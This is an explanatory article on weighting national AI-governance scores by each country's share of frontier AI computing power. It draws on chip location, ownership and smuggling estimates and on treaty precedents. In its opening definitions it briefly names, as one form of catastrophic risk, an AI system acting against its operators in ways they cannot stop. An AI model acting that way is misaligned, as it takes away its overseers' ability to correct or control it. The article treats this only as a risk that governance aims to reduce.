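# How to weight countries in an index of catastrophic AI risk

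## What is a national AI risk score, and what does weighting it mean?

A national AI risk score is a number that measures how well a government controls the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Research groups build these scores from evidence about a country's laws, institutions and international commitments, then rank countries by the result. The usual ranking counts every country equally, so a point gained by Peru counts as much as a point gained by the United States. Weighting the countries means counting each one in proportion to how much of the world's most advanced AI work takes place under its authority. The idea has some appeal because a few states, above all the United States and China, host nearly all of that work.

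Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes death or damage on the scale of whole societies. An AI system might help a small group make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, or it might act against its operators in ways they cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brought together more than 100 experts to review the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, with advisers from 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the European Union. AI also causes smaller harms, such as biased hiring software and mistaken arrests. A government can deal with those harms well and still have no plan for the catastrophic ones, so a general score for "AI governance" may be a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

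A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. To train a model, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers inside it over weeks or months until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which are hard to hide.

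Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and can often remove its developer's restrictions. Custody means holding copies of a developer's unreleased or restricted weights and being able to secure them, especially against theft. A state can have custody of a dangerous model trained elsewhere, because a data centre on its territory stores a copy. No single state has custody of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

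### From indicators to one score

A composite index combines many measurements, called indicators, into one number. The indicators come in different units, so they can't be averaged directly. For example, the existence of a law is a yes or a no, research output is a count of papers, and public trust is a percentage from a survey. The makers of the index therefore convert the indicators to a common scale before averaging them.

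Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, set out the procedure in some detail for 40 countries. They sort 43 indicators into 17 groups, or dimensions, and the dimensions into four pillars. For a yes-or-no matter the scoring is simple. A country with a comprehensive AI law in force gets 100 points, a country with a published draft gets 50, and a country with neither gets 0. For counts and other quantities their basic formula is

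score = 50 + 25 × (x − μ) / σ

where x is the country's own figure, μ is the average of all the countries and σ measures how widely the countries differ (the standard deviation). A country at the average gets 50, and a country one standard deviation above it gets 75. The researchers cut off anything below 0 or above 100. Where a few countries tower over the rest, they repeat the calculation in stages to spread out the low end. They then average indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into the final score, with some rescaling on the way.

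Equal averaging is also a choice of weights. With four pillars, each counts for a quarter of a country's score, and a critic could argue that laws should count for half. That argument is about how to weight indicators *within* a country's score, such as whether laws should matter more than research when someone judges Japan. The question of how much each country should count arises only when someone wants to combine the finished country scores into a score for the world.

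The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in China, gives the United States 77.5 points and China 71.4. The average over 40 economies is 39.3, with each economy counted equally. If we invent weights of 70% for the United States, 20% for China, and 10% split equally among the other 38 economies, the average becomes 72.3. The world would then look almost twice as well governed, although no country's score had changed. The debate about weighting countries is about how to combine their scores, and it leaves open how to score each country.

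### Three questions that one number can confuse

People may look up a country in an index to learn how good the country's rules are, how much frontier AI those rules govern, or how much risk remains uncontrolled. A country can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, so each needs its own name.

The *regime score* rates how well a state's laws and institutions control catastrophic AI risk, from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. Subtracting it from 100 gives the *control gap*, which is what the state leaves uncontrolled. The *exposure share* is the state's share of the world's frontier AI activity. It does the job that statisticians would call the country's weight, and the separate name avoids a muddle with model weights. The *contribution* combines the control gap with the exposure share to estimate how much of the world's uncontrolled risk is down to that state. The simplest way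 to combine them is to multiply, as in this invented world of three states:

| State | Regime score | Control gap | Exposure share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 10% | 8 |

State A has the best rules of the three but by far the largest contribution. The contributions sum to 46. Raising A's regime score by ten points would lower the sum by 7, while the same improvement in C would lower it by 1. That is a reason to care more about reform in A, even though C's rules are worse. Multiplication is only one option. The Financial Secrecy Index, which ranks countries by their part in hiding money across borders, uses a more complicated formula.

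Existing indices tend to include AI activity in the score itself, where it has the opposite effect. One of the AGILE Index's four pillars is a country's level of AI development, which covers research, infrastructure and industry. Scores on that pillar run from 9.2 to 94.2. Since the pillar makes up a quarter of the total, the gap between the highest and lowest countries is worth about 21 points in the final score, regardless of their laws. A country that builds more AI thus appears better governed. Another dimension, on exposure to AI risk, lowers the scores of more exposed countries, because the researchers subtract it from 100 before averaging.

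Zeng and colleagues include development because their guiding principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". That principle seems to call for comparing the two, and they do so in one part of their analysis, where they sort countries into types. They class Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "Governance Shortfallers", countries where AI development is ahead of the rules. Adding the development and governance scores together hides this mismatch, since a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

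A ready-made development score can't serve as the exposure share, because the scaling formula compresses the differences between countries. In the earlier invented example, one country has a 70% share, a second has 20% and each of the other 38 has about 0.26%. The basic formula gives the first country 100, the second 89 and each of the rest 45, so a difference of more than 250 to 1 shrinks to roughly 2 to 1. That may be tolerable for ranking countries, but an exposure share has to keep the true proportions.

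### The Global Index for AI Safety

The closest thing to a national index of catastrophic AI risk is *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo et al., February 2025), from much the same research group. It scored 40 countries on six pillars and 12 dimensions. The pillars cover the governance environment (cybersecurity and recorded AI incidents), national AI safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, safety research, participation in international initiatives, and "existential safety preemption", meaning plans against AI threats to human survival. The United States came first with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Peru came last with 15.8. The index ranks all 40 countries in one list, without adjusting for how much frontier AI each of them governs.

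The paper presents the index as a tool for each government to find its own deficiencies, and treating countries equally suits that purpose well enough. The index is not intended to apportion the world's risk or to sort countries into "paragons or laggards". It would be a mistake to read the United States' score of 76.0 as meaning that the country has three-quarters of its frontier AI risk under control.

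Much of the score has little to do with that risk. The American entry under AI safety laws is Senate bill 754, a 2015 measure on sharing information about cyberattacks, and the Chinese entry is its general Cybersecurity Law. The researchers acknowledge that most of the laws they found deal with cybersecurity and information security. In the pillar on existential safety, government planning counts for 60% and company conduct for 40%. They found no adequate planning by any government and marked that part as absent for all 40 countries. They do not state how the six pillars combine into the final score. If each pillar counts for a sixth, a complete lack of government planning for the worst outcomes lowers a country's score by 10 points out of 100.

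In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, Argentina ranks 13th with 27.9 points, just above Italy with 27.7, even though Argentina joined none of the ten international initiatives that the index tracks and Italy joined four. However, the index credits Argentina with a national AI safety institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, set up in 2024, while Italy has none.

The founding order, the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), describes a police unit whose mission is to use AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. The unit sits in the security ministry's cybercrime directorate, and its members come from the federal police and security forces. The order gives it eleven functions, among them patrolling social networks and the dark web, running facial recognition on live camera footage, predicting crimes from past records and watching large areas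 with drones. None of the eleven involves testing AI models or making AI systems safe. The unit may be on the list because Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security.

How much this mattered depends on the unpublished rule for combining pillars. If the pillars count equally and the unit earned full marks, it accounted for 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points, and without it the country would drop from 13th place to last. Italy has no entry in the list of laws and frameworks because the list omits the European Union's AI Act, which had been in force there since August 2024. The group's AGILE Index, five months later, gave full marks to countries that apply a regional AI law.

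Weighting an index by frontier activity does not correct a bad regime score, and it increases the effect of errors about heavily weighted countries. An error about the United States would change the world total far more than an error of the same size about Argentina, which would barely affect it.

The company part of the existential safety pillar has a different problem, which is that its grades cover only three of the 40 countries. The grades come from the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), for which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had a panel of experts grade six companies. On existential safety strategy, Anthropic received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D-, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each received an F. Zeng and colleagues assign four of the companies to the United States, one to the United Kingdom and one to China, but do not explain how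 they scored the other 37 countries. If they entered a zero, Peru received the same mark for having no frontier developer as China did for having one that failed. If they left the item out, those 37 countries were scored on fewer items than the other three.

A national grade is odd even for the three countries that have grades. On the usual American scale, where a D is worth 1.0 point, a plain average gives the United Kingdom 1.0 and the United States 0.5, although the company with the best grade is American. The British figure comes only from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. In another part of the same index, the United Kingdom gets a cross for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and other companies made in Seoul in 2024. The index therefore seems to count Google as American in that part but its AI laboratory as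 British in the grades.

Newer grades would help only a little. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies, having added Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic got a D+ on existential safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F. Even with these grades, 36 of the 40 countries would still have no graded company.

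Other current national indices do not appear to weight countries by frontier activity either. The Fudan index, like the AGILE Index, counts capability as part of the score. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the Global Center on AI Governance, reports results for 135 countries from an index centred on human rights. Norway, which has no frontier developer, leads with 74.66 points, while the United States has 53.34 and China 43.58.

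## Why not count every state equally?

The case for weighting countries is that the same flaw in their rules matters more in some than in others. For a catastrophe to happen, someone must train a model capable of causing one, someone must hold a copy of the model weights, and someone must run them on enough chips. A government can step in at any of these stages, but only if it has authority over the developer, the copy or the chips, and most governments have authority over none of them. For example, the lack of a law requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release is a serious flaw in a country where companies train several such models a year, but a mostly theoretical one in a country where nobody trains any.

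The middle step, that few places make or hold such models, is an empirical claim with good evidence behind it. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models, puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. These figures include chips that run finished models for customers as well as chips that train new ones. Training alone looks even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in one of Epoch's databases and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

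The exact shares depend on what one counts and when. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures, puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips. The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The examples below use 72% and 10% as stand-ins for the two exposure shares.

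### The arithmetic

To turn the argument into a sum, divide the world's frontier AI activity into equal units, say one H100-equivalent (the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) running for a day. Suppose that every unit carries the same small chance of leading to a catastrophe if nobody controls it. Suppose also that a regime score of 60 means that a state's laws and institutions remove 60% of that chance. Under those two suppositions, the multiplication in the earlier three-state example gives each state's part in the remaining risk:

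contribution = exposure share × control gap

The contributions of all states add up to the world's control gap. Subtracting this gap from 100 gives the average regime score, weighted by each state's exposure share.

Neither assumption is quite true. Chips training a frontier model are more worrying than chips recommending films, and a country with few chips may still host something dangerous. A country that scores 60 has not necessarily removed 60% of the danger, either. Other formulas can relax these assumptions. But counting every state equally also assumes something, namely that each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has the same exposure share, about 0.52%. If Epoch's figure is roughly right, that is too low for the United States by a factor of about 139.

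Suppose the United States passes a strong law and its regime score rises by ten points. If all 193 states count equally, the world average rises by 10 ÷ 193, or about 0.05 points. If the United States is weighted by its exposure share of 72%, the average rises by 0.72 × 10, or 7.2 points. Under equal weighting, 139 countries would each have to gain ten points to raise the average that much.

An equally weighted average can also rise while the countries that matter most get worse. In the hypothetical year below, the United States and China weaken their rules and lose 20 points each. One hundred small states adopt an international body's model law and gain five points each, and the other 91 do nothing. The example assumes that the 191 states other than the United States and China split the remaining 18% of activity equally.

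| States | Change in regime score | Effect on equal average | Effect on weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −20 | −0.1 | −14.4 |
| China | −20 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| 100 other states | +5 each | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| 91 other states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | | +2.4 | −15.9 |

Anyone who looked only at the equally weighted average would think this was a good year, even though the rules covering four-fifths of the world's AI computing power had become much weaker.

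The weighted average can also rise when almost every country's score falls. If the United States gains ten points, China loses ten and the other 192 countries lose 30 each, the weighted average goes up by 0.8. A reader who saw only that number would miss the collapse in those 192 countries. That collapse adds less to the risk than a similar one in the United States would, but most people would want to know about it.

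### What equal counting has in its favour

The regime score judges every state by the same standard, so a legislator in Santiago can use it to check whether Chile's rules are better than Brazil's. A state's contribution is unsuitable for that comparison because it also depends on how many chips each country bought last year, and so can change when no law has. If a state with a control gap of 50 keeps its rules unchanged but its exposure share falls from 10% to 5% because other countries build faster, its contribution halves from 5 to 2.5.

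The Financial Secrecy Index, published by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, has the same complication because it combines a country's secrecy laws with the volume of financial services it sells to foreigners. The group's *Frequently asked questions* warns that a country may move up or down because its laws changed, its volume of business changed, or another country moved. The group limits the problem by giving laws much more importance than volume in its formula.

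Contributions can also mislead because a government can shrink its own by driving developers abroad. Suppose a tenth of the world's frontier activity moves from a state with a control gap of 40 to a state with a gap of 80. The first state's contribution falls by 4 and the second's rises by 8, so the first state appears to have improved even though the world is worse off. A reader needs both regime scores to see what happened. Comparability is therefore a good reason to publish every state's unweighted regime score, but not to weight those scores equally in the world total, because the choice of weights doesn't change how Chile's score compares with Brazil's.

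Another argument for treating countries alike is that rankings change what governments do. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, argue that public ratings influence states mainly through repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputations. If that is right, an index that effectively ignores 191 countries loses its chance to influence them.

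The same two political scientists had earlier tested the idea on human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts governments into tiers by their efforts against trafficking. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) used data from 2000 to 2011 to study when countries made all forms of trafficking a crime. Among countries without such a law, those in the report were an estimated 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one in a given year as those left out. Countries on the report's "watch list" for poor performers were also more likely to pass one.

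Kelley and Simmons checked whether this result arose because American officials picked countries that were about to legislate anyway, and found little sign of it. Whether a country appeared in the report depended mainly on how much information the State Department could get and how bad the trafficking problem was. The countries with the worst ratings tended to have more corruption and a weaker rule of law, which should have made new legislation less likely. Kelley and Simmons grant that statistics of this kind can't prove cause and effect.

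Governments also respond to rankings on less emotive subjects. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that states made reforms strategically to improve their position in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. In India, several government agencies worked together to do so. Strategic reform should concern an index-maker, because a government that wants points may pass whichever law earns the most, even if that law does little about the risk.

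This is solid evidence for scoring every country and publishing the result, but it has little bearing on how to calculate a world total, because the pressure on a government comes from its own rating. Kelley and Simmons describe officials who change a policy before the next report because they are personally responsible for it and want to avoid embarrassment. A minister can rewrite a law in a year or two, but can't do much about the country's share of the world's chips, and probably wouldn't want to shrink it. Publishing the regime score therefore puts the most pressure on such a minister. A watch list based on contributions would include the United States, China and hardly any other countries, however bad the rules were elsewhere.

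The trafficking evidence has a limit when applied to AI. Kelley and Simmons stress that a rating's influence depends on the issuer's standing, and in their case the issuer was the United States, which also gives foreign aid to many of the countries it rates. For frontier AI, the United States would be the most important country rated, and the issuer would probably be a university or a non-profit. It is hard to say whether the US government would care about such a rating.

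Equal counting also gives visible credit to countries that legislate early. Under the weighted sum, a state with an average share of the remaining 18% has an exposure share of about 0.09%. If it raises its regime score by ten points, the world average rises by less than 0.01. That is little credit for acting early, and early laws can be useful because they are already in place if developers arrive. Suppose the state's exposure share later grows to 5%. It would contribute 4 with a control gap of 80, but only 1.5 with a gap of 30. A separate regime score can give credit in the year the law passes. The Tax Justice Network similarly holds that all jurisdictions "big or small" have a responsibility to reduce their part in secrecy, even though its index adjusts for scale.

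Misuse is harder to account for because a person who uses an AI model to design a pathogen might live in any country, and that country's police and laboratory regulators may have to stop them. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer's home government has some control, because it can require the developer to refuse dangerous requests or cut off the user. With an open-weight model, the user can run a private copy that nobody can withdraw. An exposure share that tracks only chips and developers will miss this part of the risk.

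But this objection doesn't support equal counting. If risk comes from users, countries with more users have more of it, so India should still count for far more than Iceland. An index-maker who thinks half of the risk comes from use could base half of each country's exposure share on its share of the world's users. If we use population as a rough proxy, the United States has about 4% of users, so its exposure share would drop from 72% to 38%. A ten-point American gain would then move the world average by 3.8 points, still more than 70 times its effect under equal counting.

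Some countries also matter because smugglers move chips through them, which no measure of local activity picks up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Malaysia seems to have been one of the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Malaysia's enforcement of export rules evidently matters more than its share of frontier activity suggests. Counting every state equally would give Malaysia a larger role, but it would do the same for countries that no smuggler uses. Misuse and smuggling are both reasons to score every state's laws, show readers the scores, and treat the weighted total with some caution.

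A weighted index would be more than a report on two countries. On Epoch's figures the United States and China would have 82% of the weight between them, but contributions also depend on the quality of each country's rules. With invented control gaps of 40 for the United States, 50 for China and 80 everywhere else, the contributions come to 28.8, 5.0 and 14.4. The rest of the world, with its weaker rules, would then account for 30% of the uncontrolled risk, nearly three times as much as China. The index would be less informative about most individual countries, however. Spread over 191 states, that 14.4 comes to less than 0.08 each, and a table in which nearly every line rounds to 0.1 is of little use to people in most of the world.

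Work on tax havens suggests that weighting can draw attention to overlooked countries. Cobham, Janský and Meinzer (2015), in *The Financial Secrecy Index*, found that the traditional lists gave too much weight to places that were very secretive but had little effect on global finance. Once they adjusted for the scale of business, Switzerland ranked first, Luxembourg second, the United States sixth and Germany eighth. If they had attributed the whole British sphere of influence to the United Kingdom, it would have ranked far above everyone else. The adjustment therefore highlighted rich countries that rarely featured in the old lists.

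The comparison with the Financial Secrecy Index has limits. Discussions of AI already include the United States, so weighting would correct the proportions but reveal few new culprits. Cross-border finance also has many large centres, and that index compresses the differences in volume between them. An AI index that kept the true proportions would be much more lopsided. Most countries would have good reason to ignore it if it published only the contributions, so it should publish the unweighted regime scores too.

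### Treaties that count both ways

Some governments may object to weighting on principle, because states have equal votes in many international bodies, and an index that gives the United States 139 times the weight it would have under equal shares may look like a ranking of great powers. But a state's right to a say is separate from its part in causing a danger. Treaty drafters have had to deal with both, sometimes in a single text.

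The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* on climate change is the clearest example. Under Article 21, it could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had joined and those parties accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Neither a large group of low-emitting states nor a few big emitters could have brought it into force alone. Once in force, the agreement gives each party one vote under Article 25. The European Union can cast one vote for each of its member states in the agreement, but only if none of them votes separately.

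Two details in Article 21 would be useful in designing an AI index. The drafters fixed the emissions data at what countries had reported by the day of adoption, so nobody could reopen the argument when the figures changed. They also specified that the European Union's ratification would not count in addition to those of its member states. An AI index that lists both the EU and France needs a similar rule to avoid counting the same activity twice.

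The parties met both conditions on 5 October 2016, less than ten months after adopting the agreement, and it took effect 30 days later. In UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016), Patricia Espinosa, then head of the convention's secretariat, called the speed unprecedented in recent experience. According to the status page for UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, 194 of the convention's 198 parties have now joined.

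An AI index could borrow the idea of reporting two numbers together. For example, it might report that 60 states now require safety tests for frontier models and that these states have 12% of the world's frontier activity (both figures are invented). Every government that acted would get credit in the count, and the share of activity would keep readers from mistaking a high count for control of the risk.

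The Paris formula would work badly as a decision rule for AI, though. No party could block the climate agreement alone, because that would have taken more than 45% of emissions and no party came close. If 72% of frontier activity is American, the United States would have a veto, because the other 192 states have only 28% between them and could never reach a 55% threshold without it.

The nuclear test-ban treaty shows how badly vetoes can turn out. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) provides that the treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The drafters chose states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or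 research reactors. The list therefore loosely reflects nuclear capability and includes Bangladesh, Peru and Norway as well as the nuclear powers. Every state on it has an equal veto, so Peru can hold up the treaty just as effectively as Russia can.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts 179 parties, but nine of the 44 listed states are not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of holdouts from eight to nine. A veto also gives each of them a reason to wait for the others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, has published the view that China would probably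 ratify if the United States did.

The treaty may still have had an effect without being in force. *Text of the Treaty*, from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, credits it with helping to build a strong global norm against testing. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. How much of the decline is due to the treaty is debatable, but recording the treaty only as "not in force" clearly leaves out a lot.

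An index that used the lowest regime score among a few key states as the world's score would have the same defect. One government could keep the score at zero for decades while every other government improved. In a weighted average, each country's improvement raises the score in proportion to that country's weight. Even so, the United States, with a 72% share, would strongly affect the result. If it scored 0 and every other country scored 100, the world would score 28.

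The test-ban treaty handles its governing council more flexibly. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), the council will have 51 seats, divided among six regions. At least a third of each region's seats, or at least 20 in total, must go to states chosen on criteria such as their nuclear capabilities and the monitoring stations they host. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order among the states that have waited longest, and the region fills the rest by rotation or election. Each council member has one vote, so capability helps a state get a seat but doesn't give it a veto.

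The list of 44 is also hard to update. States can use the treaty's procedure for changing its annexes only after the treaty enters into force, which requires every listed state to ratify it. Annex 2 still lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo as Zaire, a name the country dropped in 1997. Nuclear reactors take years to build, so a list of the countries that have them ages slowly. An AI index with a fixed list of key states, or fixed exposure shares, would go out of date much faster. Epoch's estimates suggest that the American share of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026 was six percentage points above its average since 2022.

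## Where are frontier compute, developers and model weights?

The shares of 72% and 10% used so far as stand-ins cover only chips. An exposure share should measure frontier AI activity as a whole, including the companies that train the models and the places that store them. No published figure does this. Partial measures put China's share anywhere from zero to 40%, so an index-maker needs to know what each one counts before choosing among them.

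### Chips by location

Customs records are a good source for locating AI chips. One Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre, and customs officers record what passed and what it was worth. Epoch AI arrived at the 72% and 10% in October 2026 by combining these records with data on domestic production, which matters mostly for China, where Huawei makes its own AI chips.

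This measure suits an index of governments because it can cover any country that imports chips, and because it describes something a government can act on, since officials can inspect a building on their own territory. But the customs records disagree. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

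The customs category is also too broad because it includes ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Nanos and colleagues tell them apart by price. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments they examined average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They also believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips that reach China. If the customs estimate does not account for those exports, the American share of 72% is somewhat too high.

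National shares of AI computing power go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that pace, the last nine months of sales make up about half of all the AI computing power ever sold, and a national share calculated a year ago covers well under half of that total.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents adds another error. Epoch AI converts a chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a trained model is serving users. When Epoch AI took those into account for AI agents, which work through long tasks, it found that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown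 2.6-fold. If newer chips explain the difference, countries that buy the newest chips have a larger share of the world's capacity to run models than of its H100-equivalents.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at 75% and China at 15% of the total performance of the known computer clusters in its dataset as of May 2025, but these figures are now outdated. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data, warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. A dataset that undercounts China's chips can still overstate China's share if it misses a larger proportion of the chips elsewhere.

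### Chips by owner

Another way to divide up the world's chips is by buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the sales of the main chip makers and allocates them to buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with different plausible values and reports the median.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

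The 71% is close to the 72% from customs data only by coincidence, since hyperscalers commonly build data centres outside the United States and some chips on American soil belong to other companies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, describe the same gap between ownership and location across the wider AI industry. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but found only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one position linked to its companies and four on its territory. They caution that neither kind of link, through headquarters or territory, shows on its own that a government has control.

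The estimate also assigns chips to their owners rather than their users, so the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, which are nearly all the chips they use, are assigned to cloud companies. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

The biggest drawback of ownership data for an index is that it can give a rough figure for the United States and China but almost nothing for the other 191 states. About 24% of the world's computing power belongs to neither the hyperscalers nor the Chinese companies. Named American firms own a little of this, but much of it is in a category called "Other", which includes whatever companies in France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates own. The published totals don't break that category down by country.

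### Smuggled chips and the Chinese total

The 5% for Chinese companies leaves out chips that reached China illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much they moved, working from both ends of the trade.

To estimate smuggling from the sending end, the researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres reportedly hold far fewer chips than it imported. The researchers lowered the total because some allegations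 may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

At the receiving end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, so Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024. The volume per dealer is much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the 660,000 mentioned earlier, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

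The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and bases its central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower but well inside the range. They are weaker support than they look, because one built on the other and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from the same source.

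Other evidence mostly suggests a higher figure. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in public documents over six months and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Nanos and colleagues report more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the smuggled chips are of a similar mix, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. But SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt figure dates from December 2026, so it includes nearly another year of smuggling.

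Some of the disagreement is only about units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents, and it is higher because many of the smuggled chips are newer models, more powerful than an H100.

The figures for China can be roughly reconciled by counting smuggled chips. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chinese companies' legal imports and home-made chips came to about 1.1 million, which is the "just over 5%". Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings China to nearly 1.8 million, or about 9% of the world total, with more than a third of it smuggled. The world total doesn't change, because it already includes those chips as Nvidia sales. China's share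 would be 7% at the low end of the smuggling range and 13–14% at the high end.

The median result is reassuringly close to the 10% from customs data, although the customs estimate runs into 2026 and relies on records that also have gaps. The 18% in the Taiwanese news report is a share of chips rather than computing power, and Huawei's chips account for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's big data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

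None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allowed as of April 2026. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may even build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Renting chips seems to be getting harder in Southeast Asia. In November, CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reported tighter American restrictions on chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, meant to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used. China therefore uses a larger share of the world's chips than it has, but nobody has measured the difference well.

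With the invented control gap of 50 from the earlier example, China would contribute just under 3 to the world total on the ownership figure and nearly 7 on the highest smuggling estimate. The higher figure more than doubles China's contribution but adds only about 4 to the world total, while a ten-point error in the American regime score would move the total by about 7. Better data may come from location verification, a set of methods for checking where a chip physically is, which American policymakers are considering as a way to enforce export rules.

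### How much of this is frontier AI?

All the measures so far count AI chips regardless of how they are used, and most of those chips are probably not used for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

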